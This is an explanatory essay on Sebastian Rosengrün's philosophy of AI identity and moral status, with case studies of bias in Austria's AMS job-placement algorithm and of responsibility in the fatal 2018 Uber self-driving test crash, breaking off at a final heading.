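# Sebastian Rosengrün on the ethics of AI: responsibility, bias and autonomous systems

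## Rosengrün, the introductory book and the philosophical starting point

Sebastian Rosengrün is a German philosopher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology. He taught for several years at CODE University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, and in 2021 he published *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Einführung*, an introduction in German to the philosophy of AI. Some questions in the ethics of AI concern people, such as who loses when a computer system unjustifiably disadvantages a group, and who answers for a harm when no human seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. Others concern machines, such as whether they can think, feel or act, or have rights and duties.

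Rosengrün took up the questions about machines in "Was ist KI und wenn ja, wie viele?" ("What is AI, and if so, how many?"), an open-access essay in a collection from Augsburg, *Natürliche und Künstliche Intelligenz im Anthropozän* (Rathmann and Voigt, 2021). He complains there that people who argue about a machine's mind usually don't first ask which thing they are talking about.

### From Kripke to artificial intelligence

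Rosengrün came to AI from the philosophy of language. Under his earlier name, Sebastian Krebs, he wrote a dissertation at Bamberg in 2018 on the American philosopher Saul Kripke and on possible worlds, the alternative ways things might have gone that logicians use to analyse statements about possibility and necessity. In the resulting book, *Kripkes Metaphysik möglicher Welten*, Krebs (2019) asked what kind of existence possibilities have and answered with a "metaphysical deflationism". Deflationists in general hold that such questions carry less metaphysical weight than they appear to. In *Kripke, Saul*, Krebs (2015) had earlier reviewed the German edition of Kripke's lectures on reference and existence, which deal partly with words for beings that do not exist. Uwe Voigt, who translated those lectures, later co-edited the Augsburg collection.

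The staff profile on the CODE university website, *Dr. Sebastian Rosengrün*, lists him as senior lecturer in Science, Technology and Society. It jokes that he spent his doctorate proving the existence of unicorns, which the essay also mentions alongside AI. According to the profile, he also programs, knows how to train a neural network, and was working towards a habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, on the nature of AI.

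Rosengrün writes on his Sessionize page for conference speakers, *Dr. Sebastian Rosengrün*, that he developed an educational programme at a Berlin university from 2017 to 2024 and now advises businesses on the responsible use of AI. A Karlsruhe bookseller's undated author page, *Sebastian Rosengrün*, lists him as founder and managing director of the AI Impact Lab in Berlin. It also lists a research project on ethical leadership in AI-supported production, which he leads at the University of Augsburg and the Center for Responsible AI Technologies. Such pages are meant to promote a speaker or an author. They are good evidence of what he has worked on but offer little evidence of what he thinks.

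### The introductory book

*Künstliche Intelligenz zur Einführung* came out in Hamburg in 2021. This account of Rosengrün's views is based on the essay. Its description of the book's layout is based on chapter references in the essay and in the philosopher Thomas Heichele's contribution to Rathmann and Voigt's volume.

The book is for newcomers, as "zur Einführung" ("an introduction") indicates, and it starts with the technology. Chapter 1 covers the history of AI research, the competing meanings of "AI", algorithms and neural networks. Chapter 2 is about how anyone could tell that a machine is conscious, and whether the human mind works like a computer program. Section 2.5 includes Walter Benjamin's thoughts on works of art in an age of mechanical copying. Section 3.2 discusses superintelligence, the idea of a machine far beyond human intellect, and section 4.5 presents an ethical argument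 about building conscious machines. Moral questions also come up earlier, as Rosengrün refers readers to the first two chapters for the debate on whether an AI can think, feel or act and so has rights and duties.

Heichele recommends the book as an excellent introduction to the many kinds of reflection that AI demands, and cites it throughout his own survey on subjects from neural networks to superintelligence. He has a connection to Rosengrün, who thanks him for comments on the essay.

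### Every computer or none

The essay begins with a stock example from the philosophy of language, "The present king of France is bald." A more precise definition of baldness doesn't settle whether the sentence is true, because France is a republic and "the present king of France" refers to nobody. "This AI has mental states" has the same form. Rosengrün complains that philosophers since the 1950s have worked on the predicate (consciousness, intentions, emotions) and have mostly neglected to say what the subject, "this AI," refers to.

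Rosengrün starts with the question of what the word "AI" covers. Two fields of research share the name. In one, cognitive simulation, scientists model natural intelligence to understand it, sometimes by biochemical means instead of computers. Rosengrün says that simulating intelligence is not the same as having it, just as a session in a flight simulator is not a flight, and that this field has so far produced nothing one could call an AI. In the other, computer science, "AI" is a loose collective name for software development techniques: machine learning with neural networks, language processing, computer vision, automated reasoning, planning and optimisation. Developers use them in chatbots, driving systems, military drones and software for decisions about people.

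Rosengrün then argues that every computer program is a rule-based system, a set of instructions that the hardware carries out as electronic switching. The techniques just listed are far more complex than a few if-then commands, but he holds that they reduce completely to such systems. He concludes that either every computer program is an AI or none is, depending on whether rule-based systems count as AI.

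Computer scientists can live with this, since they need only a handy label. The problem arises when someone ascribes a mind to a machine *because* it is an AI. If every program counts as AI, then Rosengrün's smartphone has mental states too, and so does an old Commodore 64. He does not dismiss that outright. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam once defended computer functionalism, the view that any universally programmable computer works on the same principle as the human mind. But on that view the machine has a mind because it is universally programmable, and calling it an AI adds nothing to the explanation. If no program counts as AI, then "this AI" is an empty name, and a sentence about it is false, meaningless or fictional, like a remark about the pink manes of unicorns. Rosengrün advises dropping the noun "AI" and naming the particular technique.

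The argument fails as a proof. Each rule-based system either is an AI or is not, but it doesn't follow that all of them are or none is. Every novel reduces to a string of letters, yet nobody concludes that either every string of letters is a novel or none is. The difference may lie in organisation, scale or what the system can do. Rosengrün mentions complexity as a possible difference between a neural network and a program that prints "Hello World", but he doesn't develop the point. The phrase "rule-based" also obscures how a neural network works. Programmers write the rules by which it calculates and adjusts itself, but the numbers that determine its answers come from training data and were not written by anyone as rules.

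The more modest claim that calling a system "AI" gives no reason to think it has a mind is still correct and useful. Anyone who thinks a system has a mind has to point to a feature of it and explain why that feature matters.

### Robots and the computers that steer them

In the essay, Rosengrün describes most supposedly intelligent robots as peripheral devices, like a mouse or a screen, rather than as bodies with brains inside. The robot's processor mainly passes signals around, while a server in a data centre does the demanding calculations for seeing, speaking and learning. That server may control any number of robots at once, and it passes some tasks, such as speech, to other programs.

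When someone breaks my little finger, Rosengrün argues, I feel the pain and suffer the wrong, not the finger. By the same reasoning, only the whole system to which the robot belongs could feel pain or have rights. The server is presumably part of that system, but it is unclear whether the separate speech program or the forty other robots on the same server are too. Rosengrün thinks the question has already become practical, because Saudi Arabia granted citizen's rights to the humanlike robot Sophia and the European Parliament worked on a concept of "electronic persons". He argues that an individual can have and exercise rights only if it is clear who or what that individual is and which parts belong to it.

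Much of this depends on how engineers built robots around 2021, so Rosengrün qualifies it with "as a rule" and "mostly". The argument about distant servers does not apply to a machine that does all its computing on board, but the next argument does.

### Theseus's computer

In the ancient paradox of the ship of Theseus, the Athenians repaired the ship by replacing its planks until none of the old ones remained, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it was still the same ship. In Rosengrün's version, Theseus is a teenager who programs AIs for fun. His favourite, Minotaurus, uses a neural network to find its way out of labyrinths. His friend Ariadne replaces the graphics card, hard disk and main circuit board of his ageing computer and copies all the data to the new disk. She then puts the old parts into her own computer and, out of curiosity, starts the Minotaurus that is still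 on the old disk. This raises the question of which Minotaurus is the original.

Rosengrün first considers hardware. He assumes, loosely following Aristotle, that a thing has some attributes essentially and others only by accident. A man who loses his left hand, for example, is still the same man. Intuition is usually enough to tell which of a person's attributes are essential, but it soon fails for computers. If an AI had mental states that came from its sensors, a webcam with slightly higher resolution would give it a quite different visual "perception", although a new webcam looks as harmless as a new pair of glasses. One can also replace a computer's central parts, which has no counterpart in humans. Experts disagree on what the central unit includes. Some count the memory, the main board and the hard disk, others only the processor or its core.

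Rosengrün argues in the essay that nobody has said whether "AI" refers to the software or to a particular piece of hardware running it. He does not decide which machine houses the true Minotaurus, and he admits that at the level of hardware the puzzle adds little to the ancient one.

### Copies, restarts and the price of a digital mind

The last puzzle, which has no ancient model, arises if we take the software to be the AI. A programmer writes source code, a text that people can read, and a compiler or interpreter translates it into instructions for the machine. If the source code were the AI, an ordinary text document would have mental states, which hardly anyone believes. It would also be impossible to tell which document was the AI, because backups and operating systems produce countless exact copies and nothing distinguishes the original. Theseus and Ariadne each have many identical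 Minotaurs on their disks. It is also unclear whether Ariadne would make a new individual by changing one line.

Rosengrün argues that if only the *running* program is the AI, each start creates a conscious individual and each exit kills one. Exiting could instead be compared to an artificial coma that ends with the next start. He answers that it would then be ethically doubtful to restart a computer without asking permission, and that the comparison fails once a programmer changes and recompiles the code, because the new version overwrites the old. Software development would amount to serial killing, and we would have to give it up on moral grounds.

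This is the strongest argument in the essay. It rests on a real difference between programs and people, and better robot hardware does not weaken it. Still, it proves less than Rosengrün wants. One can pick out a single run of a program on one machine, from start to stop, just as one can pick out a single performance of a symphony whose score exists in thousands of copies. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives "this AI" something to refer to.

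The absurd consequences follow only if programs in general are conscious. Someone who ascribes consciousness only to a few programs with a special organisation would have to worry about restarting those few, and might find that worry reasonable. To get from there to a ban on all software development, Rosengrün needs the all-or-nothing claim about rule-based systems, which is the weakest step in the essay. He concedes that computer functionalism is not refuted. He criticises some of its public advocates for being cheerful about technology while holding a view that ought to make them oppose it.

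His remarks about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to solve all or most of the tasks that until then only human intelligence could solve, have held up less well. In 2021 he treated the term as empty, like "unicorn", and doubted that anyone would ever be able to build such a system. General-purpose language models have made that comparison much less convincing. They have also made the puzzle about copies more pressing, because one trained model now serves many users at once on many machines, and there is no agreed way to count how many AIs that makes.

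### The ethics behind the puzzles

Rosengrün commits himself to no general moral theory in the essay, neither to utilitarianism nor to a Kantian ethics of duty. He draws on narrower bodies of thought:

- **The ethics of consciousness** of the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger: the first conscious machines would be at the mercy of their engineers' mistakes, so research into artificial consciousness produces needless suffering.
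- **Moral rights**: a being with certain capacities, such as the capacity to suffer, has claims that others must respect.
- **Robot ethics**, which he knows through Catrin Misselhorn and Janina Loh: it deals with how people should build and treat robots, and with whether robots themselves have moral standing.

Metzinger is the most important source for the argument. Rosengrün takes from him the idea that creating a conscious machine could wrong that machine, and uses it to criticize people who speak lightly of conscious software. He adds that Metzinger is talking about artificial consciousness, which need not come from AI techniques.

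### Deciding, acting and moral agency

A machine that brakes a car or sorts applicants is an autonomous system if it selects and carries out actions without a human directing each one. This describes how the machine works and doesn't imply that it has free will. Being a moral agent requires more, namely the ability to act for reasons and bear responsibility for what one does.

In the opening chapter of Rathmann and Voigt's volume, the philosopher Uwe Meixner denies that computers decide anything, because he thinks deciding takes a conscious subject with freedom of choice. In his view, a computer that "learns from its mistakes" merely reacts to inputs in a way determined by its program or a built-in random mechanism. Heichele leans the other way, holding that if an artificial system one day behaved as we do and resembled us closely enough in structure, we would need special reasons to deny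 it a mind.

Rosengrün says in a footnote that he doubts whether AI software gives a computer mental states, and he declines to judge whether biochemical methods could produce an artificial consciousness. He does assert that anyone who ascribes a mind or rights to a machine bears the burden of proof and must first say which individual they mean.

He does not apply this to blame, but it is easy to do so. Blaming someone means picking out the person who did the deed and is still there to answer for it. A program is a poor candidate if its maker overwrites it with an update the week after an accident. Without further argument, saying that software "decided" against an applicant means only that it produced an output.

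Company law is the basis for a fair objection. Courts can hold a company liable even if its employees, buildings and shareholders have all changed. They don't need a theory of essences to do so, because the law defines what counts as the same company. Legislators could do the same for electronic persons, so Rosengrün's puzzles don't prevent a machine from being made legally liable, whether or not that is a good idea. But legal status cannot give a machine reasons for what it does, so its moral agency would remain as doubtful as before. For now, that leaves moral responsibility with the people who build, sell and use these systems, and the essay contains no rule for dividing it among them.

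## Discrimination by automated decisions: the Austrian job-placement algorithm

In his essay, Rosengrün mentions software used for decisions about people only in passing. He does not discuss bias there or propose a remedy for discrimination, and his political examples concern the status of machines. His advice to name the technique instead of calling it "AI" also applies when software puts people at a disadvantage.

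Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a program to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The program, which became known in Austria as "the AMS algorithm", used ordinary statistical regression. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said in 2025 that "today one would probably use AI" instead, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Rosengrün would see no difference in kind between regression and AI, since he regards both as rule-based systems, and the difference matters little to a jobseeker who misses out on a training course.

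Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of a computer system unjustifiably disadvantages members of a group. Bias is a systematic distortion in data, in a model or in how people use its output. Even an accurate model can therefore lead to discrimination if people use it badly.

### How the model scored people

The AMS began work on the program in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021. Its official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), roughly "labour market opportunities assistance system". The Viennese research company Synthesis Forschung built the model. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) explains the method.

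AMAS used logistic regression, which estimates from past cases with known outcomes how strongly each characteristic is associated with higher or lower odds of success. To score a new person, the program adds up the estimates for that person's characteristics and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Its inputs were sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell of unemployment.

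The developers and the AMS defined short-term success as at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment within seven months, and long-term success as at least 180 such days within two years. People with a predicted chance of short-term success above 66% went into the high group, those with a predicted chance of long-term success below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

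Holl and colleagues printed a sample equation for the short-term target, estimated from data on people with a complete insurance record for the previous four years. Its reference person is an Austrian man under 30 who left school after the compulsory years. He works in services, has no care duties or health impairment, and lives in a district with a favourable job market. He has worked for most of the past four years without registering as unemployed. The equation gives him a 52% chance of meeting the target. The other percentages below come from the same equation.

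| Difference from the reference person | Coefficient | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |

Being 50 or over halved the odds, a much larger effect than that of sex or citizenship. Career history also had a large effect. An earlier spell of unemployment lasting 180 days or more lowered the sum by 0.80.

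The algorithm counted care duties only for women. Multiplying out all the categories gives 108,000 combinations, but the results table has 81,000 rows, the number expected if men have no separate entries for care duties. Everyone in the same row receives the same estimate, however else they differ.

### What the groups were for

Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed the technical and policy documents behind the system. They report that the AMS wanted to concentrate its spending on the middle group. People with high chances would probably find work without a course. People with low chances would get fewer of the AMS's own measures, and an outside organisation would supervise them. The AMS argued from experience that expensive programmes did not significantly raise the hiring chances of either group. In a text on communicating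 with clients, it added that outside support for the low group would free time for the middle one.

It is less clear how much the low group stood to lose. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later ruling, people in that group could still get 90 to 95% of support measures but no expensive specialist training. This restriction is milder than "less support" suggests, but someone in a disappearing occupation may need retraining.

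Because the middle group was to get the most support, a lower score did not always hurt. If the reference man had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years and took part in no programme, the equation would add 0.65, raising his chance to 68% and putting him in the high group. A woman with the same record would get 65% and be placed in the middle group, where she could get more support. Near the lower boundary, the deduction for being female would work against a woman because it could move her out of the middle group. That boundary depends on the long-term target, which has its own equation, so we cannot tell from the coefficients in the table how many women the deduction would have affected there.

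### How a score can discriminate

Orwat, in *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde*, traces bias to human decisions about the data, the development and the use of algorithms. One such decision in AMAS was to base the model on unemployment cases from 2015 and 2016. If employers in those years passed over mothers or older applicants, their refusals affected the coefficients. The regression cannot separate the effects of employers' prejudice from those of a childcare shortage, since both appear as fewer days in work. Orwat also warns of feedback loops, in which a system's results become data for its next version. If AMAS had kept older people out of training courses and they had then stayed unemployed for longer, the next estimate would have seemed to confirm their low scores.

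Incomplete or unrepresentative data can also cause harm. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its biometric identity check did not recognise him. Facial recognition makes more errors with groups that are under-represented in the data. AMAS had a comparable weakness with young people, recent immigrants and people with interrupted careers, whose records had gaps. Holl and colleagues built separate models for these groups and described the resulting estimates as only partially valid.

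The choice of what to predict is another source of discrimination. The AMS wanted to know whom its spending would help most, but AMAS estimated people's chances of employment. A course may greatly help someone with a 20% chance of being in work and do nothing for someone with a 50% chance. To decide whom to support, the AMS relied on its experience that costly programmes did little for the high and low groups. But that is an average, and a course would have worked for some people in those groups. If many of them are over 50 or have health impairments, the policy puts them at a disadvantage even when the model predicts their employment correctly.

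Finally, the score affected people only through the consequences the AMS attached to it. The same low score could have entitled a person to extra help. The AMS presented it as a "second opinion" for advisers, who were to discuss it with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. In slides from April that year, the AMS (2020) said advisers made the decisions, but it listed exceptions, such as when an AMS rule fixed the group for young people. Advisers may also adopt a score simply because it is there. The model left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing, so an adviser who accepted the score without asking about them would have missed them.

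### The "harsh reality" of the labour market

The AMS told its critics that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, the minus sign in front of "female" reflects an existing disadvantage, and removing it would make the forecast worse. The AMS defended the treatment of care duties in the same way, saying that such duties had very little effect on men's job prospects.

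This argument has some merit. Removing sex as a variable would not help a woman whose career history already reflects years of unpaid care. An agency will also struggle to make up for a disadvantage it never measures.

Allhutter and colleagues reply that the model only approximates the labour market, using data, characteristics and methods that people chose. They also object that such scoring attributes unemployment to personal characteristics and obscures its economic causes. The second objection is somewhat overstated, because AMAS did include the regional labour market, though only as another attribute of the individual.

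The better reply is that even if every coefficient in the model is exactly right, it doesn't follow that people with poor prospects should get less help. That depends on what an employment service is for, and one could use the same numbers to argue that those with the worst prospects should come first. "Harsh reality" is a fair answer to anyone who says the disadvantage the model shows for women isn't real, but it doesn't justify adding to that disadvantage.

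Orwat separately objects to what economists call statistical discrimination, which means judging people by an easily obtained fact about their group instead of doing the harder work of assessing each person. For example, an airline might go by a pilot's age instead of testing whether the pilot can still fly. Orwat acknowledges that human advisers generalise like this too. But their prejudices differ from one person to the next, whereas a program used nationwide repeats the same mistake in every office.

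### Why unequal base rates produce unequal errors

An invented example shows why better statistics cannot remove every unfairness. A model warns that certain people in two groups of 1,000 each will stay unemployed. The share who actually do, called the base rate, is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. In both groups, the model finds 80% of those who stay unemployed, and 80% of its warnings are right.

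| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay unemployed | 500 | 200 |
| Right warnings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong warnings | 100 | 40 |
| People who find work | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people for whom the model predicted an outcome, among those to whom it does not happen. Among people who will find work, those in the first group are four times as likely to get a wrong warning. Yet the model treats the groups identically on two measures that both sound fair.

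If 80% of warnings are right, there is one wrong warning for every four right ones. More people stay unemployed in the first group, so the model gives more right warnings there, and more wrong ones come with them. The wrong warnings also fall on fewer people, because only 500 in that group find work. With *b* for the base rate, the relation is:

false positive rate = share found × wrong warnings per right warning × *b* / (1 − *b*)

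For the first group this gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, and for the second 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%. As long as the first two factors are the same for both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates match or the model gives no wrong warnings at all. (A model that finds nobody would also pass.)

One can force the rates to match, but the model then either misses more people or gives less reliable warnings. To bring the first group down to 5%, the model may give only 25 wrong warnings. If 80% of its warnings must still be right, it can give only 100 right ones, and it misses 400 of the 500 people who stay unemployed. Raising the second group to 20% instead, while still finding 160 people, would mean 160 wrong warnings, so only half the warnings in that group would be right.

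The demands conflict mathematically, but which one should give way depends on what a warning does to people. If it brings an offer of extra help, a wrong warning wastes some money, and overlooking someone is the worse mistake. If it closes off a training course, as being placed in the low group of AMAS could, a wrong warning deprives someone of an opportunity, and it matters a great deal which group bears most of those errors. Choosing a fairness measure is therefore a moral decision about whose misclassification matters more.

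Holl and colleagues tested AMAS by its hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, separately for the high and the low range. Everyone in the low range is predicted to miss the target, so the hit rate there is the share of these warnings that are right. In the example, this share is the same for both groups. A good hit rate therefore does not show whether women or older people receive wrong warnings more often.

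Another measure, demographic parity, requires the same share of warnings in each group. The example fails this test because the share is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, a study inspired by the Austrian system, cites research in which people agreed with this measure most in several cases. But an office that gives extra help to people at risk may have good reason to warn a larger share of the higher-risk group. Orwat points out that developers and vendors have to settle such trade-offs, including how much error is acceptable, and that there has been little public debate about them. For a public service, that debate should take place before the program is introduced.

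### Article 22 and the courts

The legal dispute over AMAS was about data protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law permits it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

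In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority argued that no law expressly covered this kind of profiling, and that advisers with less time for each client might simply adopt the score. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, ruling that the law permitted the processing and that advisers had the final say.

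Three years later, in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice changed the legal position in a case about credit scores. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and the bank then decides whether to lend. A low score led banks to refuse in nearly all cases. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party's action depends decisively on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection. The agency would not have to explain its reasoning, because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

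Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied this to AMAS two weeks later in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The judges accepted that the employment service law gave a sufficient general basis for processing the data, including health data. But the advisers' formal power to make the final decision did not settle whether Article 22 applied. If the score largely determined a person's group and so seriously affected them, calculating it was itself a decision under that article, and the employment service law had no provision permitting one. The lower court had not established how advisers would actually use the score, so the judges sent the case back.

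On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. It held that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature" (quoted in translation by PPC Land). Advisers had to interview each jobseeker and were trained to judge prospects for themselves. They could also correct the score, and the program could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, so the authority could file only an extraordinary one.

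The victory came too late to save AMAS. VOL.AT reported Kopf as saying that the AMS had to delete everything in autumn 2020, lost work worth around 2.5 million euros, and would not revive the project. PPC Land's statement that a voluntary pilot continued during the dispute is hard to reconcile with Kopf's account. Instructions and training show what the AMS wanted its advisers to do, but only long experience could have shown how often they would overrule the score on a busy day, and AMAS never went into compulsory use.

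Having a human decision-maker does not rule out discrimination either, since an adviser with full authority can still follow a policy that disadvantages older people. The legal article *When is a decision automated?* argues that the existing categories fit poorly with systems that assist people instead of replacing them. AMAS is a good example, because the litigation dealt much more with whether the score counted as a decision than with who would have been worse off because of it.

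### The AI Act and Rosengrün's advice

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply even where a human decides. It classes AI systems for recruiting, selecting and evaluating workers as high-risk. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Recruiting*, a compliance guide from 2026, lists the duties of organisations that use them: keeping logs, ensuring human oversight, informing the workers affected and, in certain employment cases, assessing the impact on fundamental rights. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027, but EU lawmakers had not yet adopted the proposal in May 2026. Unless they adopted it before August, the duties already apply in December 2026.

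The guide also cites a judgment of February 2025 in which the EU Court of Justice upheld people's right to information about the logic of automated decisions. A company cannot withhold this information simply by invoking trade secrets. This matters for discrimination because, as Orwat notes, a person who sees only their own result can hardly tell that others fared better.

Lorch and Streitbörger object that Germany's draft reform of its equal treatment law leaves out algorithmic discrimination. In Austria, the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026) has criticised a planned law on automated official decisions and insists that humans must keep final responsibility for the state's decisions.

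Rosengrün's essay contains no rule on human oversight or equal treatment, but his advice to name the technique is relevant to how these laws are written. Article 22 refers to automated processing, so a court can apply it to a regression without asking whether a regression is AI. The AI Act covers only AI systems, so lawyers first have to separate AI from other software, which Rosengrün thinks nobody can do. An agency that uses an older statistical model could avoid the Act if the model is not classed as AI.

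But AMAS was contentious for reasons other than its technique. A neural network trained on the same cases to predict the same target, and used under the same policy on training courses, could have disadvantaged the same people. On this point the AI Act, which classes systems by their use, is more helpful than Rosengrün's advice.

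## Responsibility for autonomous systems: the fatal Uber test drive of 2018

AMAS gave advisers a score they could review before it affected a jobseeker, but a self-driving car brakes, or fails to brake, before anyone can review its output. Rosengrün discusses such machines only briefly. His essay for Rathmann and Voigt mentions driving systems and military drones as examples, without discussing any accident or weapon. According to his staff profile at CODE, he wants to understand "what it means to act responsibly", but this reveals little about his conclusions.

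If Rosengrün is right that nobody has settled what "this AI" refers to, blaming "the AI" for a death is at best premature. Other German-language authors are similarly cautious about machines that make moral choices. Frühbauer (2021) argues in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung* that programming a machine to choose in morally serious situations doesn't mean it acts morally in the full sense. Schäffner (2024) uses words such as "decision" for cars only as metaphors in *Unfallalgorithmen*.

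Rosengrün's advice to name the technique instead of saying "AI" is more useful here than it was for AMAS. The Uber car had separate components for sensing, classifying, predicting and planning, and investigators could explain what went wrong in each.

### What the car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

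| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other object | Standing still, or moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the neighbouring lane |
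| 1.5 | Other object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | – | The car begins to slow and an alarm sounds |

The car's sensors worked, and its radar first detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 110 metres away, travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). Uber's software allowed braking of up to 7 metres per second squared, which stops a car from this speed in about 28 metres. Ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, the car could have started braking as late as about four seconds after the first detection and still stopped in time.

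Those seconds passed because the software ignored an object's earlier positions when predicting its path each time it reclassified the object. It usually treated an object without a history as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software restarted its prediction with each reclassification. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

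Even then, the car did not brake immediately. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, because the system raised many false alarms and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow gently and sound an alarm for the driver. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

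The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at low speed in the rest.

Like the designers of a model that warns about unemployment, Uber had to accept more missed cases if it wanted fewer wrong warnings. It chose a smoother ride, which moved some of the risk onto people outside the car. That choice could be defensible only if the driver reliably caught whatever the software missed.

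### The driver, the company and the courts

Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone. In-car video showed her looking down until about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the programme and was looking at a work device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

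People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, which is known as automation complacency. Uber increased this danger in autumn 2017 by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. The test division had no dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs.

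Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal courts punished only the person with the least influence over the design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The term fits Vasquez only in part, because she had a duty to watch the road and the means to brake.

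### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control its behaviour and know enough to foresee it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer or the operator meets this condition.
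3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data and experience. Its makers no longer write all the rules it follows, and its operators cannot reliably predict what it will do.
4. For some harms, then, neither makers nor operators meet the condition, and the machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. Society must either give up such machines or accept that some harms have no responsible person.

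Rosengrün's claim that every program is a rule-based system doesn't refute this. Even if a neural network's output follows strictly from its input and its stored numbers, its maker may still be unable to foresee it.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically we describe it. Nobody could have predicted that Herzberg would cross that road at that minute, but it was predictable that some people would cross away from crosswalks. In negligence law, the test of foreseeability is only whether a careful person would have expected harm of this general kind. Richter, in *Responsible AI und autonomes Fahren*, lists an open environment among the standard challenges of AI safety and asks whether the data cover cases such as children on the road. Uber meets Matthias's condition if it requires only foresight of the kind of harm. Requiring foresight of the exact event would excuse a great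 deal of ordinary carelessness.

Machine learning explains little of what happened in Tempe. No engineer could have predicted the exact sequence in which the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, other object and bicycle. But people had decided that the software would discard an object's earlier positions and wait a second before braking, and they had switched off Volvo's emergency brakes. They could also change these decisions, and after the crash Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's system on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

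Vasquez, the managers and the executives each had some control. Vasquez could have braked, the managers could have kept a second person in the car, and the executives could have halted the tests. Even losing control does not always excuse the person who lost it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is still responsible for getting into the car, and the same reasoning applies to a company that puts a machine it cannot predict on a public road.

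So the Tempe crash is not an example of Matthias's gap. It doesn't refute him either, since he claims only that *some* harms have no responsible person. A suitable example would need a well-tested product, a careful operator and a failure that no reasonable person would have expected. The crash does show that a machine's apparent autonomy can make a gap seem to exist when there are several people to question. The NTSB's findings mostly concern Uber as an organisation, though, and it is much harder to say how much blame each engineer or manager deserves.

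### Who could fill the gap

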